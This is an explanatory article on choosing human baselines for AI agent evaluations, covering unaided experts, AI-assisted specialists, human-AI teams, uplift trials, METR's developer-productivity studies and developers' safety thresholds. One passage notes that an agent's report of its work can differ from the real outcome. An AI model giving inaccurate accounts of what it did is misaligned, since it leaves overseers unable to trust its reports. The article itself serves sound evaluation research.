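# Choosing a Human Baseline for AI Agents: Unaided Experts, Human-AI Teams and the Specialist with Modern Tools

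## What a human baseline is and why one task can have several

A human baseline is the measured result of people on a task, used as the reference for an AI system's result on the same task. It lets an evaluator turn a score into a comparison with people, such as "the system does this work about as well as a professional". Companies use such comparisons to decide what work to hand to AI, and developers and governments use them to judge whether a system is safe to release. People can get very different results with AI tools than without them, so one task can have several human baselines, and an AI system can be above some of them and below others.

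### What an agent evaluation measures

Most of the systems in question are agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task of many steps by itself, or with "little to no human oversight", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it. The software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop is called the scaffold. A language model alone only produces text, so the scaffold passes its commands to a computer or a web browser, feeds back the results and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. A different scaffold can change the score, so an evaluation of an agent measures the model and scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out. A person's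 score can likewise depend on their tools, and this causes most of the difficulty with human baselines.

To evaluate an agent, an evaluator typically writes a task with instructions, a working environment (usually a computer with some files on it) and criteria for success. The agent works until it submits a result or runs out of time or budget. A grader, which can be a program, another AI model or a human expert, then scores the result. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the evaluator repeats the task several times and averages the scores. Anthropic advises evaluators to distinguish an agent's account of its work from the actual outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check the database for the reservation.

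This produces a score, say 60 points out of 100, which means very little by itself because the evaluator wrote the criteria and could have made them easier or harder. Running a second agent on the same task shows which agent is better, but not whether either could do the job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from this complaint about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. It adds that some benchmark makers pick tasks because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with people.

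A human baseline makes an agent's result easier to interpret and may help predict its performance on new work, according to a review of capability metrics by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. If an agent matched people of a certain level on every task, one could predict its performance on an untried task without running it. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks agents over time, describes AI capabilities as uneven relative to human ones, so how an agent compares with people on one task is weak evidence of how it will compare on the next.

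An evaluator measures a human baseline by recruiting people, called baseliners, to attempt the task. METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They know their field but have never seen the particular project, which is usually what "expert" means in this literature. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer more than to an employee who has worked on the code for years.

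*Human Agent*, a software tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, produces a human baseline by putting a person in the model's place, with the same task data, sealed-off computer environment and scorer. The person logs in, reads the instructions, starts and stops a clock and submits an answer with a typed command, while the tool records the session. The person can also open a web browser outside the sealed environment. The evaluator has to decide whether the person may use an AI assistant in that browser, and the baseline depends on that decision.

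### Three references for one task

The unaided expert, at one end of the range, is a qualified person who works without generative AI (AI that writes text or code, or makes images, on request). The expert may still use ordinary tools, such as reference works and the trade's conventional software, and usually the internet, including search engines.

The assisted specialist is a competent but not exceptional practitioner who is experienced with AI and uses the tools that are standard in the profession at a stated date. The definition includes a date because the standard tools in 2023 differ from those in 2026. This specialist has more tools than the unaided expert and possibly less talent.

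The best human-AI team baseline is the highest result that any combination of people and AI could reach on the task within a given budget. Evaluators can only establish a lower bound for it, because there is always another combination that nobody has tried.

Actual baselines often fall between these. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its human experts directed an AI coder that wrote and ran all the experiment code, but they could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. This arrangement makes sense for a benchmark of judgment, but someone who read only the words "expert baseline" would not guess it.

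### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator builds a task around a medium-sized company's billing program. Each participant gets the code, a file of customer complaints and eight hours to fix the faults and add a new tariff. The evaluator then scores the work with 100 hidden automatic checks, each worth one point. Everyone has the same budget, because scores generally rise with the time and money spent. The figures are invented, and each represents an average over enough attempts that luck has little effect.

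| Who does the task | Score | The agent, at 60, is |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided expert | 40 | 20 points above |
| Assisted specialist | 65 | 5 points below |
| Best human-AI team | 85 | 25 points below |

The unaided expert is a senior programmer with an editor, the documentation and a search engine. The assisted specialist is an ordinary working programmer who uses a commercial coding assistant every day, but not the new agent under evaluation. The best team is two very good engineers who direct the new agent and check its work.

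All three comparisons are correct, so the agent's developer could announce that it beats human experts by half, and a critic could reply that it still trails an ordinary programmer. The 25-point gap between the expert and the specialist does not isolate the effect of AI tools, because the two people also differ in skill.

For a company whose programmers already use coding assistants, the decision depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the AI system under evaluation. Without the agent, an assisted specialist would do the billing work, so the relevant baseline is that specialist, who scores 5 points higher than the agent. The company would give up a little quality by handing over the task. The agent could still be a good purchase, since it may cost far less, but the company would also want to know whether the missing points are wrong invoices or misaligned columns.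 The company also can't conclude much about whole jobs from this comparison. METR warns that its own test tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and success criteria that no program can check.

The 20-point lead over the unaided expert would matter to a firm that forbids its staff to use AI, but this company doesn't. Even a firm with a ban could lift it and get something closer to 65. The 25-point deficit shows the employer that there is a better way to combine people and AI, but the company's own staff may not be able to manage it, because most firms do not have those two engineers.

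A safety evaluator might see the same four scores on a different task, breaking into the billing system. An agent 20 points above an unaided expert can do more by itself than a qualified person could before these tools existed, which is a reason to examine it more closely. Competent criminals with current tools can already do slightly better, since an assisted specialist scores 5 points above the agent. That offers little reassurance, because an attacker can run a thousand copies of an agent but cannot hire a thousand specialists. The best team's score of 85 shows that skilled people working with the agent get much further than the agent does alone, so its solo score of 60 understates the harm it could contribute to.

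The table leaves out uplift, which is often what a safety evaluator most wants to measure. Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated counterfactual. Researchers measure it by comparing similar people with and without access, usually assigned at random, and it can be zero or negative. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the control group in such an experiment from a baseline, which it treats as a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also used "uplift" for the improvement from one model version to another, which doesn't involve human performance.

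In biosecurity, the person of concern may well be a beginner, and none of the three baselines describes a beginner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one of its biological thresholds at meaningful help to novices, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Chatbots were not yet in general use then, so a model could cross the threshold while adding almost nothing to what a novice can already get from other AI products.

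A forecaster can't get a trend from a single measurement and has to imagine the table repeated every year. Unaided experts' scores would stay fairly steady, so if the agent's lead over them grew from 20 points to 35, that would mostly reflect a better agent. It would reveal little about employment, because people at work have tools. The assisted specialist is a more relevant baseline for employment, but the specialist's score rises as the tools improve. If the agent scores 75 next year and the specialist scores 80, the gap is still 5 points even though the agent has gained 15.

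The gap between the agent's score and the best team's shows how much people still add. In the example, the human-AI team scores 85, while the person and the AI score 40 and 60 alone. When a team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, this is called complementarity. The agent can match the best team but never beat it, because the definition also counts handing everything to the agent as a combination. A gap of zero would mean that people no longer add anything to the score on this task at this budget.

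Forecasters also use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent runs. The horizon also depends on the choice of human baseline, though less visibly. Suppose the agent succeeds on half of jobs like the billing task, and that such a job takes an unaided expert eight hours and an assisted specialist three. The agent's horizon is then eight hours or three, depending on whom the evaluator timed. In the curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to their data, the horizon enters only through its ratio to the human time, so if AI tools cut the human time on every task to three-eighths, the horizon also falls to three-eighths of its previous value, even though the agent hasn't changed.

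### Why the references have come apart

An evaluator who set the billing task in 2015 would have had little reason to draw these distinctions. Working with normal tools was nearly the same as working without generative AI, and adding the AI available then to a team would hardly have changed its score. Results would still have varied with the skill and number of people working, but the evaluator would not have needed to specify whether they used AI.

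Professional software had been absorbing automation for decades before capable AI tools arrived. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Before Copilot, programmers had autocomplete and other editor features, some of which people used to call AI and no longer do. Any comparison group has some technology, the expert said, so a measured effect is "always relative to something". For a long time, it mattered little if evaluators didn't say which technology the comparison group had. It matters more now because capable AI tools make a large difference to what one person can finish in a day, and they have become so common that professionals who work without them are getting hard to find.

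Many capability thresholds in safety policies refer to automating expert-level work without specifying whether the human baseline is AI-assisted, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. OpenAI's documents vary in how precisely they define the baseline. For AI that speeds up AI research, the Preparedness Framework measures a model's impact against OpenAI researchers' "2024 baseline", which at least specifies a year. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one of the tiers for loss of control over AI describes a model whose impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks, without mentioning a date or tools. On the billing task, an agent at 60 would comfortably meet that standard if the expert works unaided, but would probably fall short if the expert has a coding assistant.

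Disclosure is part of the remedy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they could use. The resources matter most here. If the evaluator writes "no generative AI" beside the 40, and "coding assistants in common use, November 2026" beside the 65, a reader can at least see which comparison the evaluator is making.

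## Deciding what question the baseline must answer

The best way to choose a comparison is to start with the decision that the result will inform. An evaluator can ask whoever commissioned the work what they will do if the agent scores above the baseline, and what they will do if it scores below. In the billing example, the company's decision called for a baseline of programmers who already use coding assistants. If the result wouldn't change what anyone does, the comparison is descriptive, and the evaluator needs to choose a population to describe the agent against.

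Most claims that rest on a human baseline answer one of five questions, some of which don't compare an agent with a person. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI makes people more capable has to compare people with people, and one who wants to know whether AI is speeding up research may have to compare this year with an earlier one.

### How near is the system to human ability?

People who ask this usually have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, a loosely defined term for AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out a way to measure how far a system has come. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

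An evaluator runs the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, preferably private tasks that cannot have been in its training data. A large sample of people then attempts the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. For each faculty, the evaluator calculates the percentage of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. They expect a system that falls below the median on any faculty to struggle in at least some. They would want further scrutiny even if a system reached the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

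One proposed baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. The broad sample is meant to capture the range of human ability. It excludes children and adults with less schooling because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education.

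This sample is sensible for describing a system's general ability, but poor for deciding whether it can do a job. If one adult in two hundred can program well enough to do the billing task, an agent could outperform 99% of adults and still be unable to do it. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that anyone who deploys a system for a specific purpose also has to test it on the actual workflows.

The rule about equal tools is hard to apply. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the components and an evaluator may not be able to separate them. They admit this is a bit like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. If the system can call other AI models, strictly equal tools would mean giving the people a chatbot too, and the evaluator would partly be comparing AI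 with AI. For this question, it seems better to give people the same ordinary tools but no generative AI, and to report that choice.

### Could it replace the people who now do the work?

If the question is whether an agent could replace workers, the baseline should be the people who would otherwise do the work, using the tools they have now. In most office jobs, those people are assisted specialists. The evaluator should recruit across the range of people who hold the job, since an employer who replaces a team replaces its weaker members as well as its best ones. The evaluator should also record time and cost, because the decision doesn't depend on quality alone.

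Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains an unusually concrete replacement test. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model can meet it if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. On a natural reading, models that cost five times as much as the staff would still qualify.

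Naming a particular workforce removes most of the doubt about skill level, but it leaves open whether the models must match the staff's output with or without AI tools. The difference could be large in a company that builds such tools. If the company is deciding whether to replace its staff, the relevant baseline is their output with the tools, because that is what it would lose.

Even a developer that tests models against its own staff can find the result hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

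### Does access to it make a person more capable?

Uplift is the difference in performance between people with the system and people without it, so measuring it doesn't require the agent's own score. The result depends heavily on what the people without the system are allowed to use, but many reports describe this in two or three words.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for these trials and a template for naming them. The template replaces the label "human uplift study", which doesn't specify the design or the comparison and implies that performance improves. Researchers using the template name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual. A study might then estimate "the effect of Model X on completing a bacterial culture, for graduates with no laboratory experience, compared with internet access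 with generative AI blocked". This wording is clumsy, but readers can tell what the researchers compared.

A longer template for stating the finding adds the size of the effect with a confidence interval, the period of the study and the limits beyond which the result would need more evidence. It also attributes the effect to being assigned access, since some people who have access to a system barely use it. A claim that doesn't fit this form probably goes further than the experiment allows. Under a separate guideline, researchers have to justify their control condition, which might be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice, and keep everything else the same. Giving one group both the AI and extra training, for example, would make it impossible to tell which helped. Nobody has yet piloted the guidelines as a whole, but the naming template needs little testing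 to be useful.

An invented example shows how much the counterfactual matters. Suppose 60% of beginners complete a laboratory exercise with access to a new model and the internet. Researchers could compare them with any of three control groups.

| Control group | What its members may use | Completions per 100 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The internet, with generative AI blocked | 25 | 35 points |
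| Internet only | An ordinary browser, but no chatbot | 35 | 25 points |
| Last year's models | The internet and the best model of a year ago | 55 | 5 points |

The 35 points measure how much the new model helps a beginner who would otherwise have no generative AI. This is the right figure for judging how much AI has changed the overall danger or benefit. The 5 points are closer to the effect of releasing the model, provided last year's models remain available.

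The 25 points are the hardest to interpret, because search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of their results. An "internet only" group therefore gets some AI help, and the researchers don't control how much. "Internet only" can also mean something stricter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes its control group in the abstract as having only internet access, but its methods section limits the group to non-AI resources, which would put the study in the "no AI" row. The pilot had ten participants, too few to measure the effect.

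A safety evaluator probably needs both the large figure and the small one. If every developer compares its new model only with last year's, each release can add 5 points and look harmless while the total keeps rising. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' AI. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little risk, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

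Developers can also avoid the problem of small steps by fixing the counterfactual to a date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs from top programs. A model crosses it if the team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". For non-novel weapons, the same policy's threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. A result for one population is weak evidence about the other, since a model that explains standard methods well might greatly improve a beginner's chances without helping the team.

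### Is it speeding up AI research?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and development, and with what effects. One metric compares people alone, AI alone and human-AI teams on the same research tasks. The evaluators decide in advance how the teams work, for instance whether the person reviews the AI's output, redirects the AI, supplies context or takes over parts of the task. They report each group's score and the gaps between groups.

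If AI alone does best, there is more potential for automation. If the teams do best, people still add something, but what they add depends on how the teams worked. A better team score is evidence that human oversight improves the output if the person mainly supervised the AI, but not if the two worked on separate parts without interacting. Evaluators could also run the comparison separately on safety research and on research that makes models more capable, to see whether AI is advancing faster at one than the other.

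Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately feasible. Skilled machine-learning researchers and engineers are expensive to recruit, someone has to design the rules for the teams, and each group needs a matching set of tasks. An evaluator who already has an expert baseline can add the AI-only runs at very little extra cost. A company could also ask its researchers how much AI helps them, which takes less effort but is less objective.

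The metric has several weaknesses, most of which Chan and colleagues list. Test tasks lack the ambiguous goals, long timescales and coordination of real research, and the scores can change with the scaffold. The gap between groups depends on how skilled the people are, so evaluators have to report their skill level, and human results are hard to compare from one year to the next. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because long, ambiguous problems favour teams, while well-defined problems that split into parallel parts favour AI alone. Companies may also be reluctant to publish, since a large lead for the teams would weaken their marketing of agents and a large lead for AI alone could alarm the public.

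A more basic limitation is that the experiment measures what AI could do on research tasks, not how fast the field is moving. A laboratory might have an excellent agent and still progress at the old pace because it lacks the computing power to run more experiments. The baseline for speed has to be an earlier rate of progress.

Anthropic uses such a reference in the alternative route to its threshold for automated AI research. It looks for progress in aggregate AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. The doubling must also plausibly come in large part from automation rather than extra staff or computing power. Suppose the baseline is a tripling of both computing power and algorithmic efficiency each year, or ninefold progress overall. Doubling the rate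 means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold progress.

That is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The policy's wording could be read either way until Anthropic clarified it in April 2026. The earlier wording also specified the AI progress of 2018 to 2024 as the point of comparison.

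OpenAI still appears to use its researchers' 2024 baseline as its reference for AI self-improvement. The baseline is in the version of the Preparedness Framework dated April 15, 2025 (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In a separate document on legal compliance, published on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

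Researchers in 2024 already had chatbots and coding assistants, so this baseline includes some help from AI, whereas Anthropic tries to exclude it. If those tools had made a researcher 1.25 times as productive by 2024, someone who is now five times as productive as a researcher without AI would be only four times as productive as a researcher in 2024.

OpenAI also has a higher, "Critical" threshold. An online essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, describes it as a fivefold acceleration in generational improvement, sustained for several months. The essay's main objections are that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold is met, and that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The second objection seems stronger for a reader trying to interpret the baseline. The missing definitions also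 make the essay's comparison with Anthropic's twofold threshold uncertain, since the two companies may not be multiplying the same quantity.

As a remedy, the essay proposes halting when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That rule would be easier to check, but a time horizon depends on which people the evaluator timed, so the rule would have to specify whether those people may use AI.

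### Should an organisation use the agent, the person or both?

An organisation that can choose between arrangements should test each one it could realistically adopt, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Separate scores for the agent and the person don't show how well they would do together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that the whole field should shift its attention to human-AI teams.

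Researchers usually treat a problem as solved once the best AI system, working alone, beats a human baseline, and benchmarks influence what developers build. Kulveit and colleagues infer that these comparisons push developers towards systems that substitute for workers, which risks displacing people and increasing inequality. Developers then have less reason to work on skills that matter in collaboration, such as asking clarifying questions or expressing uncertainty.

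They also argue that solo tests miss important information. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that maximising an AI's solo accuracy can make the human-AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave. They add that misuse tests already evaluate a human-AI team in effect, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

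The argument about information is convincing, and by itself justifies testing teams before a deployment decision. The argument about incentives is weaker, because a benchmark that scores only the team's output could reward a system that does everything while the person watches. To reward systems that complement people, evaluators would also have to measure whether people learn, rely on the AI appropriately and keep a sense of control, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But an employer who mainly wants cheap and accurate work has little reason to give those measures much weight, so it is unclear how much the measures would change what developers sell.

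Kulveit and colleagues accept that involving people makes evaluation slower, more expensive and noisier. They would keep solo benchmarks for cheap screening, use simulated users while developers refine a design, and reserve real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They don't want simulations to replace real participants, because current ones probably underrepresent fatigue, cognitive biases and the variety of actual users. They would also keep solo tests for systems that have to be safe by themselves, such as self-driving cars. They point to standard experimental methods for handling noise, but they regard people's differing skill at working with AI as a particularly important confounder that the field still needs to learn to measure.

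The proposed first study would use real software problems from public code repositories and compare four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working together in real time, and a person and AI taking turns. The researchers would measure how many problems each group resolves, how good the code is, how long the work takes and how well people judge when to overrule the AI. They would also test participants without AI before and after the study to see whether their skills had improved or declined.

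An organisation could use nearly the same design, but if its programmers already have a coding assistant, they should keep it in the "person alone" condition, because taking it away would make the new agent look more useful than it is. The teams should be the organisation's own staff or people like them. In the billing example, the best team scored 85, but one of the company's ordinary programmers might score 72 when directing the new agent. The company would then choose between 60 with the agent alone, 65 with its present arrangement and 72 with a programmer directing the agent, and it would have to decide whether scoring 12 points more than the agent alone is worth a programmer's time.

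### From question to reference

These are starting points, and an evaluator with an unusual decision to inform may need to depart from them.

| Question | What to measure | Reference | Generative AI allowed in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How near is the system to human ability? | The system's percentile on each faculty | Representative adults with upper secondary education | None |
| Could it replace the people who now do the work? | The agent's quality, time and cost | The people who hold the job, usually assisted specialists | Whatever they use now |
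| Does access make a person more capable? | People with access to the system | Similar people without access | None, or the models of a stated date, depending on the decision |
| Could AI do AI research without people? | AI alone and human-AI teams | Skilled researchers alone | None, or a stated set of tools |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | The current rate of progress | The rate in a stated earlier period | Whatever researchers used in that period |
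| Should an organisation use the agent, the person or both? | The agent alone, and ordinary staff working with it | The same kind of staff working as they do today | Whatever they use now |

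## Using unaided experts as the standard

An unaided expert is the obvious baseline for an AI system, since none of the expert's score comes from AI. Unaided scores should also stay fairly steady over time, so an evaluator could measure the baseline once and compare every later agent with it.

When baseliners use AI, the evaluator can't easily separate their ability from the AI's. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models build agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task with Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.8. It compared their results with the average of three attempts by Opus 4.8. The human and agent scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks, and neither side was consistently ahead. The scores may have been correlated because some tasks were hard for everyone, or because the same model did much of the work on both sides.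 A group working without AI would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Using unaided experts also keeps new results comparable with old ones. Kwa and colleagues placed models from 2019 to 2025 on a single scale of human working time. If an evaluator adds new tasks to that scale but times people who use AI, the new tasks will look shorter than equally difficult old ones.

### How METR keeps AI out of its baselines

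Most of METR's human times come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. METR's written instructions let the people it times, called baseliners, use any tools that fit their usual workflow, except AI tools, the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and online services that require an account. Copilot and ChatGPT count as AI tools but Google doesn't, so baseliners can search the web and read programming forums, even on tasks whose instructions forbid internet use. Apart from such exceptions, baseliners and agents generally receive the same instructions and can take the same actions. METR asks baseliners to work as fast as they can.

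The baseliners work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to deter cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, removing failures and attempts with problems such as forbidden AI use. They set each task's length to the geometric mean of its successful completion times.

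METR has not always barred its baseliners from using AI tools. Those working on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, had access to them, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. It is therefore slightly wrong to describe METR's time horizons as a comparison with unaided people for some of the longest tasks.

A ban on AI also leaves much of the baseline undefined. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real problems from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Both groups were skilled, so an evaluator who specifies only an "unaided expert" could mean either.

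### Twelve accountants without AI

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) reported that the company Mercor had hired 12 licensed accountants to work without AI on four tasks about closing a company's monthly books. For each task, they had to find the right numbers in a set of working files, do the calculations and deliver a table. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

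Barton calls the participants junior, although they averaged about five and a half years of experience. That is slightly more than METR's baseliners had, and METR calls them experts. Readers should look for the years and qualifications behind such labels.

The tasks were simplified versions of ones from *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark that Mercor built with the finance company Ramp. The designers had originally tried to make models fail, so they added easily missed requirements that compounded. One overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers expected junior accountants to score only 30% and mid-level ones 55%. Participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. A score of 37% therefore doesn't mean that accountants get most of their work wrong.

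Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes it as an expert marketplace for AI training and evaluation. Barton concludes that benchmarks should move towards work that was formerly impossible or too expensive. Harder benchmarks need more of the experts Mercor supplies. But Barton also states most of the limitations above, and says the results don't mean that accountants are replaceable. Mercor's interest seems a better reason to replicate the results than to dismiss the scores.

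The study provides almost no evidence about accountants who normally use AI. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the participants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement, so Barton compared unaided people with AI instead. An accountant with access to Opus 5 could presumably have submitted its answer and scored 100%. An accountant with a weaker tool, or whose employer restricts AI use, might have scored anywhere above 37%.

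The benefit also depends on how accountants use the tool. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted its output at face value and gained less. Accepting the output uncritically would have worked perfectly on Mercor's tasks, but not on tasks where the AI sometimes makes mistakes.

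### Two trials and a shortage of willing participants

Mercor could still find accountants to work without AI for a few hours. METR has had more trouble with programmers, as its two experiments on developer productivity show. Both were randomised trials in which the same people worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it, so half of each trial was in effect a baseline of unaided experts.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real problems that needed fixing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that problem.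 When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could use search engines but no generative AI.

Over 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The researchers estimated this with a regression that adjusts for difficulty:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + error

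Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. The adjustment mattered because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and a simple ratio of the averages would have given a 34% slowdown.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. An evaluator therefore can't replace an unaided baseline with people's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. The result also shows that assisted people don't always outperform unaided ones, although Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to less familiar code or to later tools.

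METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and a larger group of 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks, and this time METR paid the developers $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
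|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. A larger problem is that the developers influenced which tasks entered the trial, and the intervals account only for chance. In surveys, between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

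### How selection biases the estimate

To see the effect of withholding tasks, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take nine hours each and the other four would take two hours each.

| Tasks counted | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 62 | 38% |
| The six that the developer submits | 60 | 54 | 10% |

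If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of about 10%. The coin toss can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that the developer submits.

Selection also happens before and after this point. Some developers refuse to join because they don't want to do half their work without AI, and they probably include many who benefit most from it. Others join but don't finish the tasks the coin toss assigns to be done without AI. One developer in the second trial completed none of those. If people abandon the slowest unaided tasks, the average unaided time falls, and AI appears to save less time than it does. Losing these tasks is especially harmful because it makes the two groups of tasks differ after the coin toss has balanced them.

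All three effects make unaided work look better relative to assisted work, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. The bound is uncertain because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong. METR also notes that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

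The pay cut probably made selection worse. Suppose a developer values an hour at $100, and being randomly assigned to work without AI turns a two-hour task into a ten-hour one. The eight extra hours leave the developer $400 better off at $150 an hour, but $400 worse off at $50 an hour. At the lower rate, the incentive to withhold a task is strongest where AI saves the most time. METR thinks that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the increased selection, but pay, tools and recruitment all changed between the trials, so their effects can't be separated.

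The same effects apply to an ordinary human baseline. People who agree to work without AI may be those who depend on it least, so they could outperform the average professional working without it. The agent would then look worse than it should.

### Whether experts are losing their unaided skill

Programmers who do take part may also have become slower without AI than programmers were before they got used to it, which would make the unaided baseline unstable. In a hypothetical example from an online forum, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20. If the same slowdown applied to every task, a baseline collected today would make an agent's time horizon 2.5 times as long as a 2024 baseline would.

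In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed named loss of skill as a risk, although the survey didn't measure anyone's ability. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they break problems into parts, use a debugger and read documentation less often when they work with AI. All three skills are useful to someone working unaided, and they may weaken with less practice.

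Experiments find that people perform worse after AI help ends. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited people online to solve fraction problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 participants in the analysis, one group had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% in a group that worked without AI throughout. The drop was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. Because they chose to use it that way, other differences between people could explain the pattern.

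Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, and predictions from their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. Evaluators therefore shouldn't infer an unaided baseline from assisted work.

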